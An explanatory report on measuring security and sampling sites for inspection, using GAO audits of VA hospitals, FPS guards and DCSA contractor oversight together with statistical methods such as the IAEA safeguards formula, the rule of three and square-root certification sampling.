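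In VA surveys, 94 to 97 per cent of outpatients said they had felt safe during their visit, but about 85 per cent of the patients who received the survey did not complete it. VA weighted the answers to allow for this, which helps only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't. The worst-case method, which assumes nothing about the missing answers, puts the share who felt safe between about 14 and 99 per cent. Patients may also feel safe in a building where a weapon would be easy to smuggle in.

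VA also had a national goal to close 95 per cent of the security gaps in its building plans. Each project proposal gives the share of a gap that the project would close. A project to build 900 feet of a missing 1,000-foot fence, for example, would close 90 per cent. VA averages these percentages across a region's projects each year. It met the goal nationally in fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025, but two of its 18 regions missed it in all three years. If 16 regions scored 99 per cent and two scored 70, the average would still be almost 96.

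Headquarters never told the two regions that they were behind, and regional officials learned of it during GAO's audit. One region thought an administrative error had contributed to its low score. GAO recommended that headquarters start telling regions how they are doing.

The goal also measures planned projects, which Congress still has to fund and VA still has to build. Local officials need not propose any security project if they think other work matters more, so a region that knows of ten gaps and proposes to close one completely could score 100 per cent. A region whose projects address no security gaps gets no score. VA previously divided the gaps its projects would close by all the gaps officials had identified in planning, so gaps without a proposed project lowered the score. The two regions missed the goal under both methods.

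In a separate set of records, VA's own risk assessors listed 3,609 vulnerabilities at medical facilities from fiscal year 2023 to March 2025, each with a recommended remedy. For more than 80 per cent of the recommendations, VA had not documented whether it would act. Under the committee's standard, an agency may reject a recommendation and accept the risk, but it must record the decision and the reason. In VA's data, "approved" meant only that a facility planned to act. VA did not track how many remedies it had put in place or test whether they worked.

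The total of 3,609 vulnerabilities therefore shows that VA was looking for problems, but not whether hospitals were becoming safer, since more thorough assessors would have found more. To find that out, VA would need to follow each vulnerability from discovery to a decision, a repair and a test of the repair. FPS's assessments had a similar problem. GAO reported in 2023 that agencies did not respond to over half of the recommendations FPS made in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and did not carry out 70 per cent of those they approved.

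GAO then tested 30 facilities in six regions. At each one, an investigator walked in with a multi-tool in a backpack, and staff did not detect it. Its knife blade was longer than the 2.5 inches that federal law allows in federal buildings. At 26 facilities, an investigator also sat in a waiting room for five minutes, appearing to drink from a bottle labelled vodka. Staff confronted the investigator at one. In eight of these tests, security personnel were nearby and did nothing. At 16 facilities, investigators tried to enter areas closed to the public. They succeeded at eight, reaching areas that included treatment rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors kept them out at five, and staff stopped them after they had entered at two. At the last one, they reached staff areas but found the other doors locked.

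Of the 30 facilities that missed the weapon, 28 had no metal detector, and neither VA policy nor the committee's standard requires one. Unless staff there searched bags, they had little chance of finding the knife, so those results mainly reflect a missing control rather than mistakes by guards. The other two facilities had detectors, but one was not in use, and when the other sounded an alert, nobody questioned the investigator. Both are failures of operating effectiveness. Installing detectors in the 28 facilities would supply the missing control, but VA would have to check their daily use to avoid repeating the failures at the other two.

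GAO chose the 30 facilities by judgement, so the results cannot be generalised to the other 1,270 or so. They are still strong evidence that having accredited police and meeting a planning goal do not ensure that VA would detect a weapon. GAO's *VA Medical Facility Security* (2026), testimony to Congress in June, reported that VA had agreed with GAO's new recommendations but had not fully implemented those from 2018. VA aimed to issue a policy incorporating the committee's standard in the last quarter of 2026.

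### Counts without denominators

FPS guards caught more than 750,000 prohibited items in four years. To judge the guards, an auditor also needs the number that visitors carried, because

items caught = items carried × detection rate

The same 750,000 is consistent with very different guards.

| If guards detect | Visitors carried about | Guards missed about |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of items | 830,000 | 80,000 |
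| 50% of items | 1.5 million | 750,000 |
| 10% of items | 7.5 million | 6.75 million |

The count does prove that guards find some items. The head of the Cleveland Clinic, a private health system with nearly 300 locations, said it had put metal detectors in every emergency department and confiscated 30,000 weapons in 2023. That is good evidence that people bring weapons to hospitals and that detectors find some of them, but not of how many got through. A falling count would also be ambiguous, because guards may have become careless or visitors may have learned to leave their knives at home.

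Covert testers know how many prohibited items they tried to bring in, so an operator can calculate the share that guards caught, but only for the items and hiding places the testers used. The operator could get a second estimate by searching a random sample of visitors again after they had passed the guards, although a second search can miss things too.

Incident counts have the same flaw. VA police reported 74,706 crimes at medical facilities in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, but only 407 were liquor law violations. Across more than 1,300 facilities, that is roughly one violation per facility every six years. Staff confronted only one of GAO's 26 apparent drinkers, so the count may be low because people rarely intervene. VA officials also said police are less likely to charge people over alcohol than over illegal drugs.

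The crime figures depend on location as well. Groups of facilities in mostly urban areas averaged 214 crimes per facility, against 123 in mostly rural areas, and VA officials said that the rates reflect crime in the surrounding area. Urban facilities may also be larger and have more visitors. Ranking hospitals by crimes per facility could therefore make a well-run city hospital look worse than a quiet clinic with no guards. It would be fairer to compare crimes per 100,000 visits among nearby hospitals. Each facility's total is still useful for deciding where to put police officers.

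### Averages and the weakest site

An average can be accurate and still mislead, particularly when every site holds the same asset. Suppose an organisation keeps a copy of one secret design at each of 20 sites, and each site has a 1 per cent chance of a successful theft in a year. The chance that a given site gets through the year safely is 0.99. If the sites are independent, meaning that a theft at one makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 20 get through is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 18 per cent. For *n* independent sites that each have a yearly risk *p*,

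chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

All 20 sites hold the same design, so a thief who copies it at any one of them has the secret. If the yearly risk averages 1 per cent per site, the chance of losing the secret within ten years is about 87 per cent. To keep the yearly chance for all 20 sites down to 1 per cent, each site would need a yearly risk of about 0.05 per cent. The 1 per cent average would be a reasonable guide to the organisation's losses if the sites held separate stocks of laptops, since a theft at one site would leave the other 19 stocks intact.

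The risks also differ between sites. Suppose 19 sites have a risk of 0.1 per cent and one has a risk of 10 per cent. The average is about 0.6 per cent, which looks better than before, but the chance of at least one theft is still nearly 12 per cent. Halving the risk at all 19 low-risk sites would reduce that chance only to about 11 per cent, while halving the risk at the high-risk site would reduce it to about 7 per cent.

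The 18 per cent figure assumes that thefts at different sites are independent. If thefts always happened at all 20 sites together, the chance of at least one would be 1 per cent, the same as for a single site. If two sites never suffered thefts in the same year, the chances would add up to 20 per cent, so 18 per cent is close to the maximum. Real sites probably fall between these extremes. If half of each site's risk came from a shared cause that hit every site at once, and the other half were independent, the total would be about 10 per cent.

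Security weaknesses at different sites often have a shared cause. For example, the Interagency Security Committee lets agencies that build many similar facilities, such as child-care centres, use a single template of security requirements. The template saves work and prevents some mistakes, but a flaw in it could appear at every site. The committee requires site-specific assessments to cover risks that the template misses.

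Correlation appears to lower the total only because the calculation holds each site's risk at 1 per cent, which may be wrong against a determined thief. A thief who finds a flaw at one site can try it at the others, and one who fails at one site can move on to the next, so similar sites can raise each other's risk. The thief can also choose where to start. If 19 sites would each stop 99 per cent of attempts and one would stop half, the average is almost 97 per cent, but a thief who knows which site is weak succeeds half the time.

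Auditors of a programme like this should therefore look at the worst site and the number of sites below a minimum standard, as well as the average. The committee already does something similar when deciding how much protection a campus of several buildings needs, using the highest rating of any tenant for each factor, such as the threat to tenants.

### When a measure becomes a target

Once managers are judged on a number, they can improve it without improving security. This tendency is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

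US Customs and Border Protection had fallen behind on security assessments, which the committee's standard required at least every three years for higher-risk buildings. The agency owned about 215 such buildings and planned to clear the backlog by the end of fiscal year 2018. GAO had doubted that the schedule was feasible, but in 2018 it confirmed that the backlog was gone. The agency had assessed some buildings for the first time and arranged for FPS to assess others that it did not own. It had also lowered the security level of 39 buildings, which gave it two more years to reassess them, and assessed 15 small buildings within two weeks.

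These steps may all have been justified. GAO noted that the agency had based the lower levels on the committee's standard and on assessments of the buildings, and one day may be enough for a small office. But the backlog would have disappeared even if the new levels had been wrong or the visits careless. An auditor could check the levels by working them out again for a random sample of the 39 buildings.

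VA's planning goal is open to similar pressure, since regions could raise their scores by leaving out of their plans any gap they can't close completely. GAO reported no sign that any region had done this, and the two that missed the goal had not known they were missing it. If headquarters starts reporting scores to the regions, as GAO recommended, it will also need to check which gaps they leave out.

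GAO's 2006 report listed resistance to manipulation among the qualities of a good measure, along with balance, so that one priority does not crowd out others. Some of the organisations it studied took practical steps to guard against these problems. The Australian agency with the risk model also had its audit unit measure security independently, so that officials could compare sites and decide where to make adjustments. The financial firm that changed its alarm measure kept adding and dropping measures as it learned which were informative.

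Covert tests are harder to manipulate, but whoever runs them chooses the item and the hiding place. A manager who must reach 90 per cent detection could have testers carry something obvious. If the test records were as vague as FPS's, an auditor might not notice.

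## How many sites must be inspected, and what does a clean sample prove?

Even honest, demanding tests can cover too few sites to support a conclusion. Suppose auditors choose ten of the 100 storerooms by lot, arrive unannounced and find all ten doors locked. Before agreeing that the operator can report its storerooms as secure, the auditors should calculate how often a sample of ten would find every door locked if some of the 100 doors did not lock.

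A site is defective if it fails the standard the auditors are checking. The detection probability of an inspection plan is the chance that it finds at least one defective site if a stated number exist. A plan can have a high detection probability for 20 defective sites and a very low one for a single site, so the probability means little unless the auditors also state how many defective sites they assumed.

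### The chance of missing every defective site

Say that five of the 100 doors do not lock. The auditors miss the problem only if all five are among the 90 sites they do not visit. The first defective site is among those 90 with a chance of 90 in 100. If it is, 89 unvisited places remain among the other 99 sites, so the second escapes with a chance of 89 in 99, and so on:

chance of missing all five = 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 = 0.58

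If five of 100 sites have a faulty door and auditors visit ten sites at random, they will find at least one of the faulty doors only 42 per cent of the time, so ten clean visits are the more likely result.

| Sites inspected, of 100 | If 1 is defective | If 5 are defective | If 20 are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 99% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 95 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

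Ten visits are a reasonable check for a widespread fault but not for a rare one. The auditors must visit 45 sites to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of five defective sites, and 95 sites to have the same chance of finding a single defective site.

### The safeguards formula

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons, work known as safeguards. A plant may hold tens of thousands of containers, and inspectors cannot measure them all. In a technical manual, IAEA (1982) gave a short formula for the number to check:

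n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, or sites, d is the number of defective ones and b is the accepted chance of missing them all. If auditors visit n of the N sites, the chance that they miss any one defective site is 1 − n/N. If we treat these misses as independent, which is a simplification, the chance of missing all d defective sites is (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

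For five defective sites in 100 and b = 0.05, the fifth root of 0.05 is 0.549, so n is 45.07, which rounds up to 46. The exact answer is 45. The formula overestimates n because it uses the first fraction in the exact product five times, although each later fraction is slightly smaller. The manual also gives a closer approximation, n = ½(1 − b^(1/d))(2N − d + 1), which yields 44.2 and rounds up to the correct 45. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation saves the agency's inspectors at most three samples in cases that matter for safeguards.

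The short formula is exact when auditors decide on each site separately, with the same probability, rather than drawing a fixed number of sites. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), on auditing digital records, compares the two methods. They usually have similar chances of finding a bad item, except when a large share of a small population is bad and the sample is tiny. With 50 bad items in 100 and a sampling rate of 1 per cent, drawing exactly one item finds a bad one half the time. Deciding item by item does so only 39.5 per cent of the time, because it often selects nothing.

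Before using the formula, auditors have to choose d, which the IAEA derives from the harm it wants to prevent. In one of the manual's examples, a plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 1,500 kg is missing. A thief who empties containers must empty 75 to take that much, so d is 75 and the inspectors check 470 containers. A thief who takes only a fifth of the material from each container must tamper with 375, so a sample of 96 is enough. But a crude check, such as tipping a container to feel its weight, would not reveal that a fifth was missing, so those 96 containers need a precise measurement. The inspectors make quick checks on many containers and slow, precise ones on a few.

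The same reasoning suits a programme whose losses add up across sites, such as one protecting separate stocks of laptops. But when every site holds a copy of the same secret, one weak site is enough to expose it, so d is 1. The formula then reduces to n = N(1 − b), and the auditors must visit 95 per cent of the sites.

The effect of programme size on the number of visits needed depends on whether inspectors are looking for a fixed share of defective sites or a fixed number. If 5 per cent of sites are defective, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one requires 45 visits in a programme of 100 sites, 57 in one of 1,000 and 59 in one of 10,000. If exactly five sites are defective, the same chance requires 45, 450 and about 4,500 visits. A national regulator can therefore check for a common fault with a few dozen visits, but cannot rule out a handful of bad sites without visiting a large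 share of all sites.

The 95 per cent detection probability is also a choice. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an example of checking fresh nuclear fuel with a 50 per cent detection probability for large defects. A 50 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five faulty storerooms would take 13 visits instead of 45. Even odds of being caught may deter a government that would lose a great deal if caught, especially if inspectors come back. But finding no faults in 13 visits would be a weak basis for telling the storerooms' owner that the doors are locked.

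### How much can a run of clean tests support?

Some tests have no fixed population. A tester can carry a knife through a checkpoint any number of times, so N drops out of the calculation. If guards fail each test independently with probability p, the chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, that chance is just above 5 per cent for 58 tests and 4.8 per cent for 59.

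Under the zero-failure rule, 59 clean tests support the claim that the failure rate is under 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the failure rate were 5 per cent or more, auditors following the rule would wrongly approve the guards less than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that these particular guards have a failure rate under 5 per cent. That probability would also depend on what the auditors knew about them beforehand.

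Stricter claims need many more clean tests. Showing that a failure rate is under 1 per cent takes 299, and showing that it is under 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Each number is close to 3 divided by the rate. After n clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new operation. They credited it to the statistician James Hanley and gave it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3 per cent, but not one of 2 per cent.

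Requiring zero failures can also reject good programmes. Guards who fail 1 per cent of tests are well within the 5 per cent limit, but they would get through 59 tests without a failure only 55 per cent of the time. If the auditors allow one failure, they need 93 tests to support the same claim. *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2021), on European checks of measuring instruments, works out plans that limit the risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one to 5 per cent each. For a very large batch, where good means 1 per cent faulty and bad means 7 per cent, inspectors test 109 instruments and accept the batch if no more than three fail.

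The auditors have to set the number of tests and permitted failures before they start. An operator that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 59 clean tests in a row, even if its guards are poor.

### The 27 tests and the 30 tests

Mixed results need a confidence interval, the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with what the testers saw. GAO's testers got 14 detections in 27 attempts at federal buildings. The lower end of the interval is the detection rate at which 14 or more detections would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, about 32 per cent. The upper end is the rate at which 14 or fewer would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, about 71 per cent. This 95 per cent interval covers both guards who miss two-thirds of prohibited items and guards who catch most of them. Ten times as many tests with the same proportion of detections would narrow it to roughly 46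 to 58 per cent.

GAO investigators carried a multi-tool into 30 veterans' hospitals, and staff detected it at none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/30, or 10 per cent, for the detection rate, and the exact calculation gives 9.5 per cent. The limit is one-sided because only the upper end is in doubt. Allowing 2.5 per cent for error at the upper end, as in the two-sided interval for the 27 tests, raises the exact limit to 11.6 per cent.

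Both calculations assume that the tests were chosen at random from the population the auditors want to describe. GAO chose the buildings and hospitals by judgement, so neither range applies to the guards or hospitals it did not test. An interval accounts only for the chance error in random selection. When sites are not chosen at random, the error comes from whatever guided the choice, such as a preference for large sites, nearby cities or places with a bad reputation. Testing more sites chosen the same way would narrow the interval without making it more accurate for the untested sites. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, an international standard for plant inspectors, therefore separates statistical sampling from convenience, haphazard and targeted sampling. Haphazard sampling is the easiest of these to mistake for random sampling. For example, an inspector who picks sites "at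 random" from memory will tend to pick the ones that come to mind most easily.

The range of 32 to 71 per cent still shows how little 27 tests would settle even with random selection. The hospital results support a wider conclusion that depends on how detection works rather than on random selection. Most of the 30 facilities had no metal detector, and any other hospital that has none and does not search bags would presumably miss the knife too.

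### The square-root rule in certification

Private certifiers face the same sampling problem. A company with 100 branches may want a certificate that its management system, meaning its rules and procedures for quality or safety, meets an international standard. MD 1 (IAF, 2023), a document from the International Accreditation Forum, sets how many branches the certifier must visit. The forum was an association of the bodies that accredit certifiers. The first audit must cover the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. The yearly follow-up audits cover 0.6 times the square root. Recertification covers the full square root again, or 0.8 times it if the system has proved effective.

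IAF reissued MD 1 in October 2023 and ceased operations on 1 January 2026, when a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over. UKAS (2026), Britain's accreditation body, announced in August that the new body had replaced MD 1 with Global ACI-TECH-3-001, "with no substantive change to text".

For 100 sites, the square root gives a sample of ten. If five sites are defective, a random ten would include at least one of them 42 per cent of the time, as in the first example, and the six sites in a follow-up audit would do so 27 per cent of the time. Over a full cycle of a first audit and two follow-ups, the certifier might visit 22 different sites. If the same five sites stayed defective throughout, the chance of visiting at least one of them would be 72 per cent.

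Those figures are generous, because MD 1 requires only a quarter of the sample to be random. The certifier chooses the rest to cover a wide range of sites, considering complaints, past audits, size and other differences. Three of the ten sites must be random, which gives a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one of five defective sites. If the certifier's judgement is good, the other seven visits may find faults more often than random ones would, but nobody can calculate by how much.

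The rule does better in large organisations if faults are widespread. In MD 1's example, the certifier visits 42 of 1,700 local branches. A random sample of 42 would have an 89 per cent chance of including a defective branch if 5 per cent of the branches were defective, but only a 12 per cent chance if five branches in all were defective. With 5 per cent defective, a square-root sample would reach the 95 per cent standard at about 3,400 sites. European Accreditation has explained that an organisation with two sites gets visits to both at the first audit, one at each follow-up and both at recertification.

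IAF justifies the rule mostly on non-statistical grounds. Its main argument is that the certifier is judging one management system that operates in many places. IAF aims for "adequate confidence" across all the sites in an audit that is "practical and feasible in economic and operative terms", and the document gives no detection probability and no derivation of the square root. IAF allows sampling only where the sites do very similar work, as franchise stores or bank branches do. A central office must control the system, collect data from every site and have the power to order corrections. The organisation's internal audits must cover every site, and the certifier audits the central office at least once a year.

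If any site has a major failing, the whole organisation is refused its certificate until it corrects the fault, and it cannot avoid this by dropping the site from its application. When one site has a failing, the organisation must investigate whether other sites share it, and the certifier must visit more sites until it is satisfied that the organisation has regained control.

This argument is convincing for faults that come from the centre. If head office issued a flawed access rule to all 100 storerooms, one visit could reveal it, and ten would be plenty. The argument is much weaker for local lapses, such as doors propped open at five sites, because a good central rule is no evidence that those five follow it. For such lapses, the certificate relies heavily on the internal audits. MD 1 addresses part of this problem. It rules out sampling where a standard requires auditors to examine local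 factors that vary, and stricter schemes override it, including the separate rules for certifying information security. Where sites do significantly different work, the certifier must visit all of them at the first audit and 30 per cent in each follow-up year.

### Repeated tests at one site

The zero-failure rule applies to independent tests, but tests at the same site usually share the same guards, supervisor and door. Suppose testers make 60 clean attempts, ten at each of six sites. If the guards at a site always behave alike, the auditors have only six independent results. The upper limit on the share of bad sites is then 39 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for 60 clean attempts at 60 sites.

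Most cases fall in between. Statisticians describe the likeness of results within a site by a correlation r, which is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are always the same. With m tests at each site,

effective number of tests = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.2 in the example, the 60 attempts give about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the upper limit is roughly 13 per cent. GAO made 27 attempts at 14 buildings, about two at each. If the correlation were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 18 independent attempts, and the interval would widen from 32–71 per cent to about 28–76 per cent, even if GAO had chosen the buildings at random.

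Plant inspectors often encounter clustering, because insects gather in some boxes of fruit and leave others alone. The plant-inspection standard and the North American manual, NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, both include a formula for clustered pests, the beta-binomial, which lets the infestation rate vary from place to place. For a security auditor with a fixed budget, the lesson is to spread the tests over many sites. Repeated tests at one site are still useful for assessing that site or learning how much its performance changes between shifts.

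### Inspectors who miss defects

The calculations so far assume that every visit to a defective site reveals the defect. *Design of generalized fuzzy multiple deferred state (GFMDS) sampling plan for attributes* (2023) calls the absence of measurement error "one of the blind assumptions" of sampling plans. Safeguards specialists separate the probability that inspectors select a defective item from the probability that they identify it as defective once they examine it. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann extended the IAEA's calculation to instruments that sometimes miss a defect.

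If inspectors visit n of the N sites and notice a defect with probability q when they visit, each defective site escapes detection with a probability of about 1 − q × n/N. In the storeroom example, 45 visits gave a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of five defective sites. If inspectors notice only half of the faulty doors they examine, that chance falls to 72 per cent, and they would have to visit 90 sites to restore it to 95 per cent. If they notice fewer than 45 per cent, even visiting all 100 sites is not enough. Money may then be better spent on training inspectors than on more travel.

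Auditors can estimate q by sending a second team to some of the same sites, without telling it what the first team found, or by planting known faults and counting how many the inspectors report. The two-team estimate will be too high if both teams overlook the same kind of fault.

Inspectors can also fail a sound site by mistake. If they do so once in 100 visits, a programme with no defects has a 36 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 45 visits. If a single defect counts as detection, the auditors need to recheck every reported failure before drawing a conclusion.

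### Different kinds of site

A random sample drawn from all 100 sites may by chance include hardly any of the most important ones. To avoid this, auditors can stratify, which means dividing the sites into groups of similar ones and sampling each group separately. If 60 of the storerooms are in offices, 30 in warehouses and ten in laboratories, the safeguards formula with the same b and d gives 45.07 per cent of each group. That rounds up to 28 offices, 14 warehouses and five laboratories, or 47 visits in all.

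The IAEA's manual shows that this protects against a thief who spreads the theft across groups. In its example, a plant has seven groups of containers, almost 68,000 in total, and the inspectors sample 994. The thief takes 1,500 kg of uranium, 600 kg from each of the two largest groups and the rest from three others. The inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of missing the theft in each of the two largest groups, but only a 4.4 per cent chance of missing it in every group. In general, the chance of missing the theft in one group is b raised to the power of that group's share of the stolen total. Multiplying these chances together adds the exponents, and since the shares add up to 1, the overall chance of missing the theft is b.

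Stratifying helps most when defects are concentrated in one kind of site. If all five defective storerooms are in laboratories, visiting five of the ten laboratories misses them all 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for a simple random sample of 45 sites. But the 95 per cent figure applies to the programme as a whole, and five visits are too few to support a separate conclusion about laboratories when faults are rare. If two of the ten laboratories were defective, auditors would have to visit eight to have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

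The groups also have to be fairly uniform. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, pointed out that the IAEA formula assumes every container in a group holds the same weight, which is rarely quite true. A thief who empties the fullest containers first needs fewer of them, so d is smaller than it would be if every container held the average weight, and the sample should be larger. The same applies to sites that hold different amounts of something worth stealing.

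### Borrowing from similar sites

When a programme covers hundreds of sites, most will have only a few tests each. Three clean tests at one site are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. That range is too wide to be much help to a manager deciding where to send more guards.

Auditors can also use results from similar sites, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose tests at many comparable sites show an average failure rate of 10 per cent, and the variation between sites suggests giving that average about as much weight as 20 tests. The auditors then start each site with a record of two failures in 20 tests and add its own results.

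| Results at the site | Its own failure rate | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 3 tests | 0% | 2/23, or 9% |
| 3 failures in 3 tests | 100% | 5/23, or 22% |
| 0 failures in 100 tests | 0% | 2/120, or 2% |

With only three tests, a site's estimate stays close to the average, while with 100 it depends mostly on the site's own results. The size of the starting record, 20 tests here, should come from the data. It should be larger if the sites are nearly identical, and smaller if they vary widely so that each site's own results count for more.

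*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for using prior information when no failures have been observed. Starting assumptions meant to be neutral can give different results. After three clean tests, one common choice gives an estimated failure rate of 20 per cent and another gives 12.5 per cent. The paper also argues that a cautious upper limit can backfire when used in a further calculation, and advises analysts to be "candid" rather than "conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related objection to the rule of three, that combining several of its limits compounds their pessimism. If 20 sites each have 30 clean tests, the upper limit for each site alone is about 10 per cent. Averaging those limits would also give about 10 per cent, but the 600 clean tests together, if independent, put the average failure rate under 0.5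 per cent.

Earlier results from the same programme can serve a similar purpose. Under ISO's (2022) audit sampling standard, auditors can use previous inspection results to set a level of trust, which helps determine how many items they check.

Borrowing data from other sites is particularly risky in security because it pulls the estimates for unusual sites towards the average, and an attacker is looking for the unusual site. In the table, a site that failed all three of its tests has an estimated failure rate of 22 per cent, which is sensible if the failures were bad luck but badly wrong if the site has no working lock. The pooled figure is a reasonable basis for estimating the state of the programme, but three failures in three tests are a reason to inspect that site's door again.

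## Which sites should inspectors visit when they cannot visit them all?

The sampling calculations so far mostly gave every site the same chance of a visit. Regulators usually start with the sites they think are riskiest, which makes good use of a small staff if they have judged the risks correctly.

DCSA, which conducts most US background investigations, also has to choose which sites to visit. It oversees more than 12,500 contractor facilities cleared to work with classified information, and covers an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of US classified contracts. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit published in April, examined how the agency manages the risk of leaving many facilities unvisited.

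### How many facilities can the agency review?

The Defense Department's baseline is a security review every 12 months for facilities that hold classified material or have foreign ownership that the government has taken steps to contain, and every 18 months for the rest. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) may schedule a review earlier or later depending on risk. In fiscal year 2023, 9,611 facilities were due a review and DCSA completed 3,618 reviews, or 38 per cent of that number. It completed 4,634 in fiscal year 2025. At that pace, inspectors reach the average facility about every 2.7 years.

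In a June 2023 request for more money, DCSA's director gave a lower estimate of coverage, writing that the agency had the resources to oversee "only about 25-30 percent of the cleared industrial base". A DCSA staffing study from the same month put coverage at 40 per cent, and an agency overview in January 2024 put completed reviews at around a third of those required. Some of the spread may come from different denominators, since 3,618 reviews are 38 per cent of those due but 29 per cent of all 12,519 facilities. The lowest estimate is also out of date, as the number of reviews in 2025 was equal to 37 per cent of all facilities.

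The director's preferred option would have added 436 field staff when DCSA had 294. By September 2025, the Under Secretary's office that oversees DCSA had adopted none of the options, and its officials told GAO they lacked the data or requirements to take further action. GAO recommended that the office decide openly what to do about the shortage, for example by accepting longer gaps between reviews or giving the military departments more of the work. The department agreed, and in August 2026 it promised new review timelines and a risk plan by the end of September 2027. GAO still lists all four of its recommendations as open. Longer gaps would raise the share of required reviews that DCSA completes even if it made no more visits.

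### How the agency ranks risk

DCSA issues guidance each year on which reviews to accelerate or defer. The main risks it lists include a long gap since the last review, technology that foreign adversaries are seeking, and foreign ownership with no review in more than 18 months. A software tool called Safeguard combines 17 indicators into a risk score for each facility. Field office chiefs then set the schedule. In 10 of GAO's 12 focus groups with regional staff, participants said critical technologies were a key factor in setting priorities.

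Regional staff have little means of checking whether these priorities fit their own area. Headquarters sends them a spreadsheet every two weeks, which one participant described as "about 50 columns of gobbledygook". The agency's main database cannot identify trends, so staff have to export the data and analyse it themselves. The Mid-Atlantic region has about 45 per cent of the facilities under foreign ownership or influence, so a national trend could easily be wrong for it or for the other three regions. GAO recommended better analytical tools for the regions, and the department plans to act on this by December 2026.

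DCSA set up the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center in 2019 to oversee the facilities it considers least risky. These are about 5,000 facilities, 40 per cent of the total, that hold no classified material themselves but whose staff work with it at other sites. In June 2025 the centre had 11 civilian employees and 47 contractors. It conducted 100 remote reviews in fiscal year 2025, and at that rate it would need about 50 years to review every facility once. The plan for fiscal year 2026 was 800 to 1,200 reviews, with the help of eight staff borrowed from the regions.

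Between reviews, the centre uses automated data feeds to look for warning signs and sends alerts to the regions. Its officials told GAO that they could count the alerts but had difficulty measuring outcomes. All 12 focus groups criticised the centre, and one participant said of its facilities that "every one of them is a mess". Regional staff may mostly see facilities that somebody had a reason to refer to them, so we can't conclude from this remark that the thousands of others are as bad, and 100 remote reviews a year are too few to establish that they are fine.

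### A ranking that confirms itself

In September 2025, DCSA's records listed 1,032 open vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that contractors had not yet fixed and that staff had typically found in reviews. The records also listed 815 violations during the year, such as classified information on an unclassified computer system, most of them reported by the contractors themselves. A facility that nobody has reviewed and that reports nothing therefore has a clean record in both sets of data, even if its security is poor.

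A regulator that ranks sites by recorded faults will tend to send inspectors back to the places they already visit. They will find faults there, because most places have some, and the new findings will appear to justify the ranking. GAO did not publish Safeguard's 17 indicators, so outsiders cannot tell how heavily past findings count. The rule about long gaps between reviews helps counter the tendency to revisit the same sites by moving neglected facilities up the list.

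Suppose a regulator has 500 offices and 500 warehouses, and 10 per cent of each are deficient. Its inspectors can make 100 visits a year. Out of habit they visit 80 offices and 20 warehouses, and find eight deficient offices and two deficient warehouses. Because they found four times as many deficient offices, a manager sends all the next year's inspectors to offices. Dividing the number of deficient sites by the number of visits would have prevented this mistake, since the rate was 10 per cent in both groups. But once nobody visits warehouses, inspectors can't calculate a new rate for them, and won't detect it if the share of deficient warehouses rises to 30 per cent.

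Suppose the regulator uses 20 of the 100 visits for sites chosen at random from all 1,000. The table shows the average results once the warehouses have got worse, assuming for simplicity that new faults replace the ones that operators repair.

| How inspectors use 100 visits | Offices visited | Deficient offices found | Warehouses visited | Deficient warehouses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow past findings | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
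| 80 follow past findings, 20 by lot | 90 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Next year, the 80 switch to warehouses | 10 | 1 | 90 | 27 |

The chance that all ten warehouse visits would find no deficiencies is only about 3 per cent. The random visits also give an unbiased estimate of the share of deficient sites across the programme, because on average four of the 20 sites visited are deficient, which matches the true share of 20 per cent. The regulator has to record the random visits separately, since mixing them with the targeted visits brings back the bias.

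When the ranking is right, random visits find fewer faults than targeted ones. If only 2 per cent of warehouses were deficient, the 20 random visits would find 1.2 faults on average, while 20 more office visits would find two. That seems a small loss for learning whether the ranking still holds. If DCSA chose a tenth of its reviews at random, it would have about 460 random reviews a year. If 10 per cent of facilities were seriously deficient, its estimate of that share would usually be within three percentage points, far narrower than the worst-case bounds that its present coverage allows. This estimate would also have given the Under Secretary's office some of the data it said it lacked.

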